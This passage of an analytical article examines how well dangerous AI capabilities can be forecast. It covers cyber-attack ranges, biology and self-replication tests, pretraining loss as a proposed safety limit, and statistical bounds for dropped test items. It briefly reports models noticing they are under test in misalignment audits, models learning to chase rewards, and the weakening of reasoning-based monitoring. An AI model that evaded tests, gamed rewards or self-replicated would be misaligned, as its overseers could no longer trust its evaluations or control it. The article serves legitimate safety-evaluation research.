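Real attacks combine many steps, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Before that, a forecaster who counted only finished attacks would have recorded only zeros.

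Progress looks more gradual when measured by steps completed. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If every step is equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95% per step and a 21% chance of finishing, while an average of 22 implies a 46% chance of finishing. Both models finished less often than these estimates predict, but with ten attempts each, this could be bad luck.

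Steps also differ in difficulty, and a model can get stuck at a particular one. The AI Security Institute found that the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Even so, a forecaster could have seen from the step counts that a finished attack might be close.

The clearest jump came on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK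 cybersecurity test* (2026).

The result overstates what an ordinary user could do. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But these factors probably don't explain a change in success rate from 0% to 100%, unless the error helped only the newer models.

### Biology and self-replication

Tests of biological knowledge look very different. On the AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience score 38%. Models scored about 40% below that in 2022 (roughly 23%) and about 60% above it in 2025 (roughly 61%). Small models would have scored lower than the best models of 2022, but they would probably still have given enough correct answers for a forecaster to fit a trend for many of the questions.

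The institute scores the laboratory protocols that models write on a scale from 1 to 10, and a protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. A forecaster could have tracked any earlier improvement on this scale, but if the institute had marked each protocol only as feasible or not, every score would have been zero until then.

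In one of the institute's studies, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers reached that judgement by testing finished models, so even when a test has a usable trend, there may be no forecast of its results.

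Self-replication tests measure whether a model could copy itself to other computers. They include buying computing power and passing the identity checks that banks require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 such tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

An average near 5% may still hide a usable trend. A model that succeeds half the time on one of the 11 tests and never on the other ten averages 4.5%. The later results were similarly uneven. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them.

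### Which tests a filter would have dropped

The table shows whether the rules that OpenAI and ByteDance used, which drop items that small models never solve, would have removed the tests above. The last column is a judgement, because the results come from frontier models rather than a series of small models. But small models rarely solve what the best models of the day cannot, so where frontier models scored zero, small models very likely would have too.

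| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Would a filter have dropped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, whole attack | None (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Every completed run (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| The Last Ones, whole attack | None before April 2026 | 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | Yes |
| The Last Ones, steps | 16 of 32 (Opus 4.6) | 22 of 32 (Mythos Preview) | Only the later steps |
| Expert hacking tasks | None before April 2025 | 73% (Mythos Preview) | Yes, in early 2025 |
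| Apprentice hacking tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 | Most of them, probably |
| Self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 | Most of it, probably |
| Laboratory protocols | Not feasible before late 2024 | Feasible | Only if marked pass or fail |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 23%, 2022 | About 61%, 2025 | A minority, probably |

The dropped tests are mostly the ones closest to a real attack. Taking over a network is already a large part of the harm, whereas answering a biology question is several steps from making a weapon. On this evidence, a forecast built only from the kept tests would have been more informative about models' knowledge than about what they could do with it.

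These tests are not a random sample of dangerous abilities, though. To stay ahead of the models, evaluators keep writing tests that current models fail. Scores on a new test will often start near zero for that reason alone, whatever its subject.

### The same pattern on harmless tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that measures how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. Nobody considers it a test of a hazardous capability. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the environments when the benchmark launched in March 2026, while frontier models scored under 1%.

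ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup by September. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes results in which GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November. The eight-month rise since March is about as steep as anything in the hacking record, and a filter applied in March would have dropped nearly the whole test.

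Some of the early zeros reflected how testers ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. On one game, no model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings. A forecaster using the official setup would have dropped five levels that an existing model could solve.

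Ordinary software work followed a similar path, though more slowly. The AI Security Institute found that success rates on programming tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to above 40% by mid-2025. A fast rise from near zero is therefore common on long or unfamiliar tasks, and it is weak evidence that dangerous skills scale differently from other skills.

### Why dangerous items may still be dropped more often

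There is reason to expect new dangers among the dropped items, because an ability that first becomes dangerous in the next frontier model must be one that small models lack or have only weakly. If small models could already carry out an attack reliably, the danger would not be new, since these models are cheap and would already have made it widespread.

A model can perform a hazardous task weakly without failing every time. If it completes an attack once in 500 attempts, it may pose little threat, but repeated sampling can detect that success and keep the item in the forecast. The argument therefore shows that new dangers will be among the hard items, but not that they must be among the items with no signal.

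The need to get every step right pushes scores on hazardous tasks towards zero. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, describes models that do well on single hacking tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. The AI Security Institute saw something similar in biology in 2025. Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish, making errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

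Examples of dangerous skills may also be rare in training data. Far more ordinary Python programs are public than examples of attacks on industrial equipment, and developers can remove some hazardous text. Snell and colleagues found that abilities appeared in weaker models after fine-tuning on more examples, which suggests that scarce examples could delay an ability until models are larger.

The evidence for this is mixed. Cooling Tower, another of the AI Security Institute's ranges, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute reported that when the first version of Mythos Preview failed it, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not in the specialised industrial part. A lack of rare knowledge therefore did not stop the model in that case.

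### Why danger may make little difference

Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. If the two skills improve together, a forecast of programming ability will also be quite informative about hacking ability, even if a filter drops every hacking item.

Researchers can compare progress in hacking and software skills using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from results published by METR, a research non-profit. These rates are close enough to suggest a common cause, although two skills can grow at the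 same rate without one predicting exactly when the other will reach a dangerous level.

Tests that measure time horizons can also keep long tasks that no model can do yet, because researchers fit the horizon to successes and failures together, using human completion time as a guide to difficulty. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* also includes commands that take a person less than a minute, so that even old models succeed at something. It found that the time horizon doubled about every five months.

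Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI model. The institute notes that models fail some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard. The estimate is least reliable for long tasks, which matter most. The institute's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few measured human times for them.

### What smooth overall trends can hide

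Overall measures of AI progress often rise smoothly even when scores on single tests jump. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise states that aggregate capabilities improve predictably with scale, but that it is difficult to predict when specific capabilities will appear.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built an overall measure from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that

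score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the S-shaped curve that Truong and colleagues used for single items, applied to whole tests, with α setting how sharply scores rise. The best models' capability rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

Even when overall capability C grows in a straight line, the score on a single test can rise steeply. On an invented hacking test with α = 6 and D = 3, if the best model starts at C = 2.2 and gains 0.55 a year, it scores 0.8% now, 18% in a year and 86% in two years. Someone who knows the test's difficulty can forecast this rise.

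But the difficulty is hard to estimate while every model is failing. If D were 2.7 instead of 3, the same model would score 4.7% now and 57% in a year. On a test with 20 independent items, it would now have a 38% chance of solving none, so a score of zero would not rule out the lower difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them. For a hazardous capability, that error would make the forecast date of the rise too late.

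Overall trends can also break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves, fitted to earlier results on four measures, predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: an overall capability index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. The best description was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off improvement, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

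The fourth measure, built from a programming test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that did accelerate cover mainly mathematics and programming, where developers can train models easily because a computer can check the answers. A program can also check many hacking tasks by testing whether the model found the hidden text. Most biology laboratory work can't be checked this way, so the findings give less reason to expect the same acceleration there.

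The trend in hacking also changed quickly. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Over the five months from November to April, the horizon would grow to 1.5 times its length at the first rate and 2.1 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

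The institute had said its curve was not a prediction, so this was not strictly a failed forecast. The institute also cannot say precisely how far the two models exceeded the trend, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks. But anyone who had planned safeguards around the November trend would have had less time than expected.

### Jumps between releases and jumps with compute

A capability can jump from one release to the next even if it rises smoothly with training compute. Suppose the success rate on a cyber range rises smoothly from 1% to 90% as training compute grows tenfold. If a developer releases only the models with the least and most compute, the public won't see the gradual rise between them, and ten attempts with the weaker model will probably all fail. Testing intermediate models might have shown that rise.

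Between releases, developers change the data, the post-training and how long a model can spend on a problem, as well as the amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities (2026)* finds that some tasks quickly reach a ceiling set by model size, while on others, notably mathematics, the ceiling keeps moving over time. If hacking is more like mathematics, forecasts from a ladder trained with this year's methods will underestimate what next year's methods can achieve with the same compute.

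Mythos Preview improved without a new release. A newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With so few attempts, the change from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. But the AI Security Institute concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do.

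Better tools add to the gains. The AI Security Institute raised a leading model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 points in two weeks by improving the model's instructions and the software around it. In another comparison, the institute's best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised setup needed.

More computation at test time can matter just as much, but the gain varies widely. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt, scores rose by about 12 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling a 16-million-token limit added 0.3 points. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and newer models usually gained more from large limits than older ones.

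A forecaster can therefore drop an item for reasons that have little to do with the model's size. Suppose an attack takes at least 5 million tokens and the test stops at 2.5 million, the limit the institute uses for its time horizons. Every model will score zero on that attack, however capable it is. Raising the limit later will produce a jump that no compute ladder could have forecast, because the token limit caused the earlier zeros.

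## Pretraining loss and the safety rules that use forecasts

Pretraining loss seems to avoid the problem of dropped items because it covers every token in a text, including those the model predicts badly. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers use it as a basis for shared safety limits. Using loss this way would solve the problem only if developers can forecast it and infer from it which capabilities to expect.

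### A break in the loss trend

OpenAI reports its loss as log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732 by November 2026. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%, and one with a loss of 0.732 gives it 48%.

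Most of the fall in loss came in 2026. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

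A break like this makes a forecast by date badly wrong. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a loss of 0.732, OpenAI would take 1.5 to 2.4 years to reach that range at the old rate, but 2.5 to 4 months at the new one. A safety team that had planned around the old trend would have lost more than a year of preparation, even though no test items had been dropped from the forecast.

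The break doesn't show that the scaling law for loss failed, because that law relates loss to training compute for one way of training, and OpenAI's graph shows loss by date. When a developer improves its data or training method, the whole curve of loss against compute moves down, and a series of small models trained the new way could still predict the large model's loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. That version would help to distinguish a failure of the scaling law from an improvement in data or training method.

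The steep rate may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, around March 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI was catching up, extending the new line would overestimate how fast loss will fall, but the forecaster in early 2026 would still have been wrong.

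Some of the curve's shape could come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to measure loss on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for this. Correcting for it would mainly affect the early part of the record, so it is unlikely to remove a fall in 2026.

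Anthropic's data provide a partial check. In December its chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). 机器之心 reports that loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and then to 0.225 by November, or about 0.043 a year. The later rate is roughly twice the earlier one, and nearly half of the later fall comes from a model that Anthropic has not released. The two companies measure loss on different text, so the levels are not directly comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

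### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, first because it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards them for solving problems.

The clearest case comes from OpenAI's own models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. 机器之心 gives more of the figures:

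| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is also large. Epoch AI has estimated that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on its own version of the index, and at that rate 22 points would take about 16 months.

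Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Loss is still useful for comparing generations, since the 2026 models with much lower losses also score much higher, but it is less useful for comparing models with similar losses.

Improvements in loss and capability have sped up at different times. Epoch AI's capability index accelerated when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss barely moved. When loss began to fall steeply in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching change in trend. In a research note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Models can write at length on both indexes' tests, so getting better at using those tokens can raise scores without a change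 in loss. METR presents this as a possible explanation and says that such notes get less review than its reports.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress happens without improvements in loss. He fitted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress would have continued with no improvement in loss (95% interval 35% to 75%). The loss figures account for differences in how models split text into tokens. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

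### What loss leaves out without dropping anything

Pretraining loss is an average over all text, so it can give a hazardous skill almost no weight. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to write a working exploit, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The probability it gives to each correct token rises from 0.7% to 37%, but the average loss falls by only 0.00004, which is too small to see in figures with three decimal places.

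The choice of text also matters, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and a forecast for code may not hold for virology. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, since losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated and gave nearly the same headline estimate. But the reversal that Lourie, Hu and Cho found on CoQA suggests that the kind of text matters more when forecasting a particular skill than when forecasting a general index.

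To predict a hazardous capability from loss, a forecaster needs to know the loss at which that capability appears. Nobody can learn this from models that all fail the relevant items, so the problem of dropped items arises here too. At OpenAI, for example, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but nobody knew this would happen at that loss until a model reached it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

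Pachocki accepts much of this. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes what he writes about the capabilities he expects at the next level: "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that developers may not be testing for them today. He argues that loss can warn of new capabilities in general, before anyone has written a test for them. That is an advantage over a forecast built from chosen test items, but a warning that doesn't identify the danger gives a safety team little idea which safeguard to build.

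### A common limit on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The agreement would specify what they must achieve first, which might include a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

A rule that limits pretraining loss needs no forecast of any particular ability, because developers can measure loss directly and predict it well before a run. But somebody has to set the limit, and a limit of 0.70 is safe only if nothing intolerable appears at losses above 0.70, which weaker models have.

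Loss per token is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a model's total loss on a passage is 60, the average is 3.0 when the passage is split into 20 tokens and 2.0 when it is split into 30, even though the model predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead fixes this particular problem.

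Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding another training objective. This would not hurt sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To make the capability index look worse, developers would have to either make a worse product or file a false report, and auditors could catch a false report more easily than a manipulated loss.

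*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite loss on ordinary text, for the same reason that one unsolved problem makes OpenAI's log average infinite. An auditor would spot the missing letter at once. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler versions, and about legitimate changes in training that make it unclear what counts as gaming.

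Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He compares four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. Those with stronger pretraining did better in an automated misalignment audit, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test, which could explain part of its low score. Stronger pretraining also has a drawback, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, where monitors could read it.

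Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, conclude that a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. One of their main concerns is that if developers keep inventing better training methods while the limit holds, the first one to break it could quickly return to something close to the original trend. This would create a jump between releases that no earlier model's scores had foreshadowed. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

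Ivanov's estimate supports the concern about later training. If it holds for the leading developers, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most, and perhaps less, because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Loss is available before reinforcement learning starts, but most of the other measures aren't, because they require a trained model. The disagreement with Pachocki is therefore partly about timing.

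### Where safety rules rely on forecasts

A missed jump does more harm when a safety rule relies on a forecast than when it requires a test of the trained model. Suppose a developer starts building a safeguard that will take six months. The forecast puts a dangerous ability a year away, but the next model has it in three months. If the rule requires a test before release, the developer finds the ability and has to hold the model back for another three months, until the safeguard is ready. A rule that relied on the forecast alone would let the developer release the model without the safeguard.

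Developers' frameworks mostly follow the first pattern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training create and deploy biological weapons. Developers link the results of capability assessments to decisions about development and deployment. One assessment has novices simulate the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and measures how much more often they succeed with it. No public framework seems to let a developer skip tests of this kind because a forecast based on predictable test items was low.

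A rule based on tests can still contain a forecast. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023 and since revised, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods. Anthropic aimed to set warning thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the dangerous level. That works if ability grows steadily, since a test will then fall inside the buffer. But an ability that goes from no warning sign to dangerous within a threefold increase can appear between two tests.

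The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The decision on whether a model's risk is acceptable rests on an assessment that includes testing the model. If a forecast missed a jump, the signatory would therefore mainly lose time to prepare, provided the tests were good enough to find the ability.

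Laws that use compute thresholds come closer to the second pattern. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26 FLOPs. A developer knows its planned compute before training, so the duties can start early, but the threshold rests on the assumption that the most capable models also take the most compute. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure. The duties might then never apply to that developer.

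Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, the level at which the EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This lower threshold would cover more models, but better training methods could eventually make it obsolete too.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing a model partly by showing an upper limit on the risk it poses. A test can provide that limit only while the model still fails some of it. The AI Security Institute has already seen models solve nearly all of its longest hacking tasks. Once a test is that easy, developers have to rely more on judgement and extrapolation.

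Tests before public release can also come too late, because staff use new models first. Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve is the strongest one in use inside the company. Anthropic's proposals include giving outside evaluators access to such models, and waiting some days after training before using a new model for AI research. Protection against theft has to start even earlier, because thieves could copy a model as soon as training produces it. The developer therefore has to choose its security measures from a forecast, before it has a finished model to test.

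## Correcting the bias or bounding it

A developer planning safeguards around a forecast can publish either one forecast score, adjusted for the dropped items, or the full range of scores those items could produce. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the trade-off as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. It therefore makes sense to start with the range that assumes nothing about the dropped items, then see how much each added assumption narrows it.

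### The worst-case range

Let π again be the share of items kept and μ1 the target's average on them, and suppose for now that the forecast of μ1 is exact. The target's average on the dropped items must lie between 0 and 1, so its full-test average μ satisfies

πμ1 ≤ μ ≤ πμ1 + (1 − π)

The target solves none of the dropped items at the lower end and all of them at the upper end, so the width of this identified interval is the share of items dropped. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* gives the shares that ByteDance's clustering method kept, so we can work out the interval for three of the paper's tests. The last column assumes a score of 60% on the kept items.

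| Test set | Share kept | Width of the range | Full-test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 94.4% | 5.6 points | 56.6% to 62.2% |
| MATH | 76.8% | 23.2 points | 46.1% to 69.3% |
| BBH | 53.4% | 46.6 points | 32.0% to 78.6% |

A real forecast of μ1 will be slightly off, but that error matters much less than the dropped items. ByteDance's largest error on any predictable subset was 1.6 points, which would move each end of the MATH range by 1.2 points.

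Worst-case ranges are an old idea that statisticians were slow to accept. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried them in the 1950s on surveys with missing answers and gave them up because they were often so wide. That objection applies to BBH, where a range from 32% to 79% is of very little use to a developer, but not to MMLU-Pro, where the developer gets a usable answer without assuming anything about the dropped items. Chen and colleagues also show that no narrower range can be justified from the same data without adding an assumption, so the BBH range is wide because of the data.

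Manski criticises economists who can't pin down the quantity that matters for policy and instead estimate a different one that they can. A forecast that covers only predictable test items risks making the same substitution, unless its readers only wanted to know about those items.

The worst-case range doesn't help forecast a single dangerous ability. If a forecaster drops the only task that requires a working exploit, the range for that task is 0 to 100%, even if the range for the whole test is narrow.

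### Assumptions that narrow the range

A natural assumption is that the target will score no higher on the dropped items than on the kept ones. Its full-test score then can't exceed μ1. In the MATH example, this lowers the upper end from 69.3% to 60%.

This is plausible for MATH, where many of the dropped items are very hard, but less so for BBH, where ByteDance's filter dropped easy and hard items alike. The filter can also drop groups of items on which small models' scores have already levelled off, and those may be easier for the target than the rest. A jump could also break the assumption if most of the dropped items depend on one missing skill, because a target that acquires it might do better on them than on the kept items. Within a few releases, models went from never succeeding on the Zero Energy cyber range to succeeding in every completed run, so a safety team has reason to take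 this possibility seriously.

The lower end rises if the forecaster assumes that the target will do at least as well on the dropped items as some existing model. If that model solves 15% of the dropped MATH items, the lower end rises by 3.5 points, to 49.6%. With both assumptions, the range is 49.6% to 60%, less than half its original width. The second assumption is usually reasonable for an average, but on Hindsight Neglect a larger model did worse than a smaller one.

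Reviewers can narrow the range by reading the dropped items, without any theory about scaling. If they find that a fifth of the dropped MATH items have no correct answer, and confirm that the scoring program accepts no answer to those items, the upper end falls by 4.6 points.

Assuming that the target will do equally well on the kept and dropped items narrows the range to a single number. Anyone who reports the kept score as the full score makes this assumption. Manski thinks assumptions of this kind are rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives a weaker version, that the data are missing at random, but this doesn't help with items that every small model failed, because those items have no kept counterparts.

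Chen and colleagues narrow the range with a rough substitute for each missing value. They studied customer-service conversations that only some customers rated, and had language models estimate satisfaction from the conversation. This made the ranges about 89% narrower. On a scale of 1 to 5 with 40% of ratings missing, the worst-case range for the average is 1.6 points wide, so the same reduction would leave about 0.2 points.

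The estimates don't have to be accurate for this to work. But once we know a customer's true rating, the estimate must not help us predict whether the customer left a rating. A forecaster might use the time each item takes a human expert in the same way. The condition would probably fail, because even among the items the target can solve, those that small models failed are likely to take people longer.

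### Tipping points

A forecaster can vary an assumption instead of fixing it, and find the value at which the conclusion changes. This method is called sensitivity analysis, and that value is called the tipping point.

Suppose a forecaster keeps 77% of the items, forecasts a score of 70% on them, and has agreed with the safety team that a full-test score of 60% would require new safeguards. The kept items contribute 0.77 × 70, or 53.9 points. The rest depends on the dropped items:

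| Average on the dropped items | Full-test score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 53.9% |
| 10% | 56.2% |
| 20% | 58.5% |
| 26.5% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 63.1% |
| 70% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 76.9% |

The target crosses a threshold T if its average on the dropped items exceeds the tipping point, (T − πμ1)/(1 − π), which here is 6.1/23, or about 26.5%.

The safety team now only has to judge whether the target could plausibly average above 26.5% on the dropped items, which is much easier than forecasting its exact score. ByteDance's results give some idea of how hard that judgment is. On MATH, the method's implied average for the dropped items was off by at most about 6 points with a good anchor model and by at least 14 points without the anchor. Suppose the method implies that the target will solve 15% of the dropped items, as in the earlier invented case. An error of 6 points would still leave the target below 26.5%,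 but an underestimate of 14 points would put it above.

Tipping points are also sensitive to the forecast for the kept items. Raising that forecast from 70% to 72% would lower the tipping point to about 20%, while reducing it to 68% would raise the tipping point to about 33%. A forecaster should therefore publish the tipping point for a range of forecast scores on the kept items.

Expressing the tipping point in odds can help. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (Lee, Morikawa and Kim, 2026) uses a single number, γ, for how strongly selection depends on the outcome. When outcomes are either success or failure, the odds of success among the missing cases are e^γ times the odds among comparable observed cases, so the odds are equal if γ is zero. In our example, the odds of success are 2.33 on the kept items and 0.36 on the dropped items at the tipping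 point, so γ is about −1.9. The target stays below the threshold only if the odds of solving a dropped item are at least 85% lower than the odds of solving a kept one.

Lee and colleagues try to estimate γ from data instead of varying it. Their method needs a variable that is related to the outcome but plays no direct part in selection, and every kind of case must have some chance of being selected. In a simulation based on 50,000 health-screening records, the method was less biased than a simpler one but had a larger typical error. Its estimates were also less precise, and its confidence intervals less reliable, when the variable was only weakly related to the outcome.

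When people remove items by hand, a hidden influence may affect their choices. Bjelac and colleagues bound the resulting bias by the product of three numbers. One is a scale factor that the analyst can calculate from the data, and the other two measure how strongly the hidden influence affects the outcome and the selection. If the scale factor is 50 points and the strengths are 0.3 and 0.2, the bias can't exceed 3 points. The analyst can choose plausible strengths by considering whether the hidden influence could matter as much as recorded ones, such as an item's subject. But this method also requires every kind of item to have some chance of staying in, so it doesn't cover a rule that automatically removes unsolved items.

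A developer may still have to act when the range includes the threshold. Manski recommends choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse the action turns out than the best choice would have been. Suppose building an unnecessary safeguard causes a loss of 1 unit and lacking a necessary one causes a loss of 10. The worst regret is 1 from building it and 10 from not building it, so the developer should build it. This rule doesn't require a probability for the dangerous outcome, which is useful when nobody can estimate one. It can also be very cautious, because it gives unlikely outcomes in the range the same weight as likely ones.

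### Why reweighting fails

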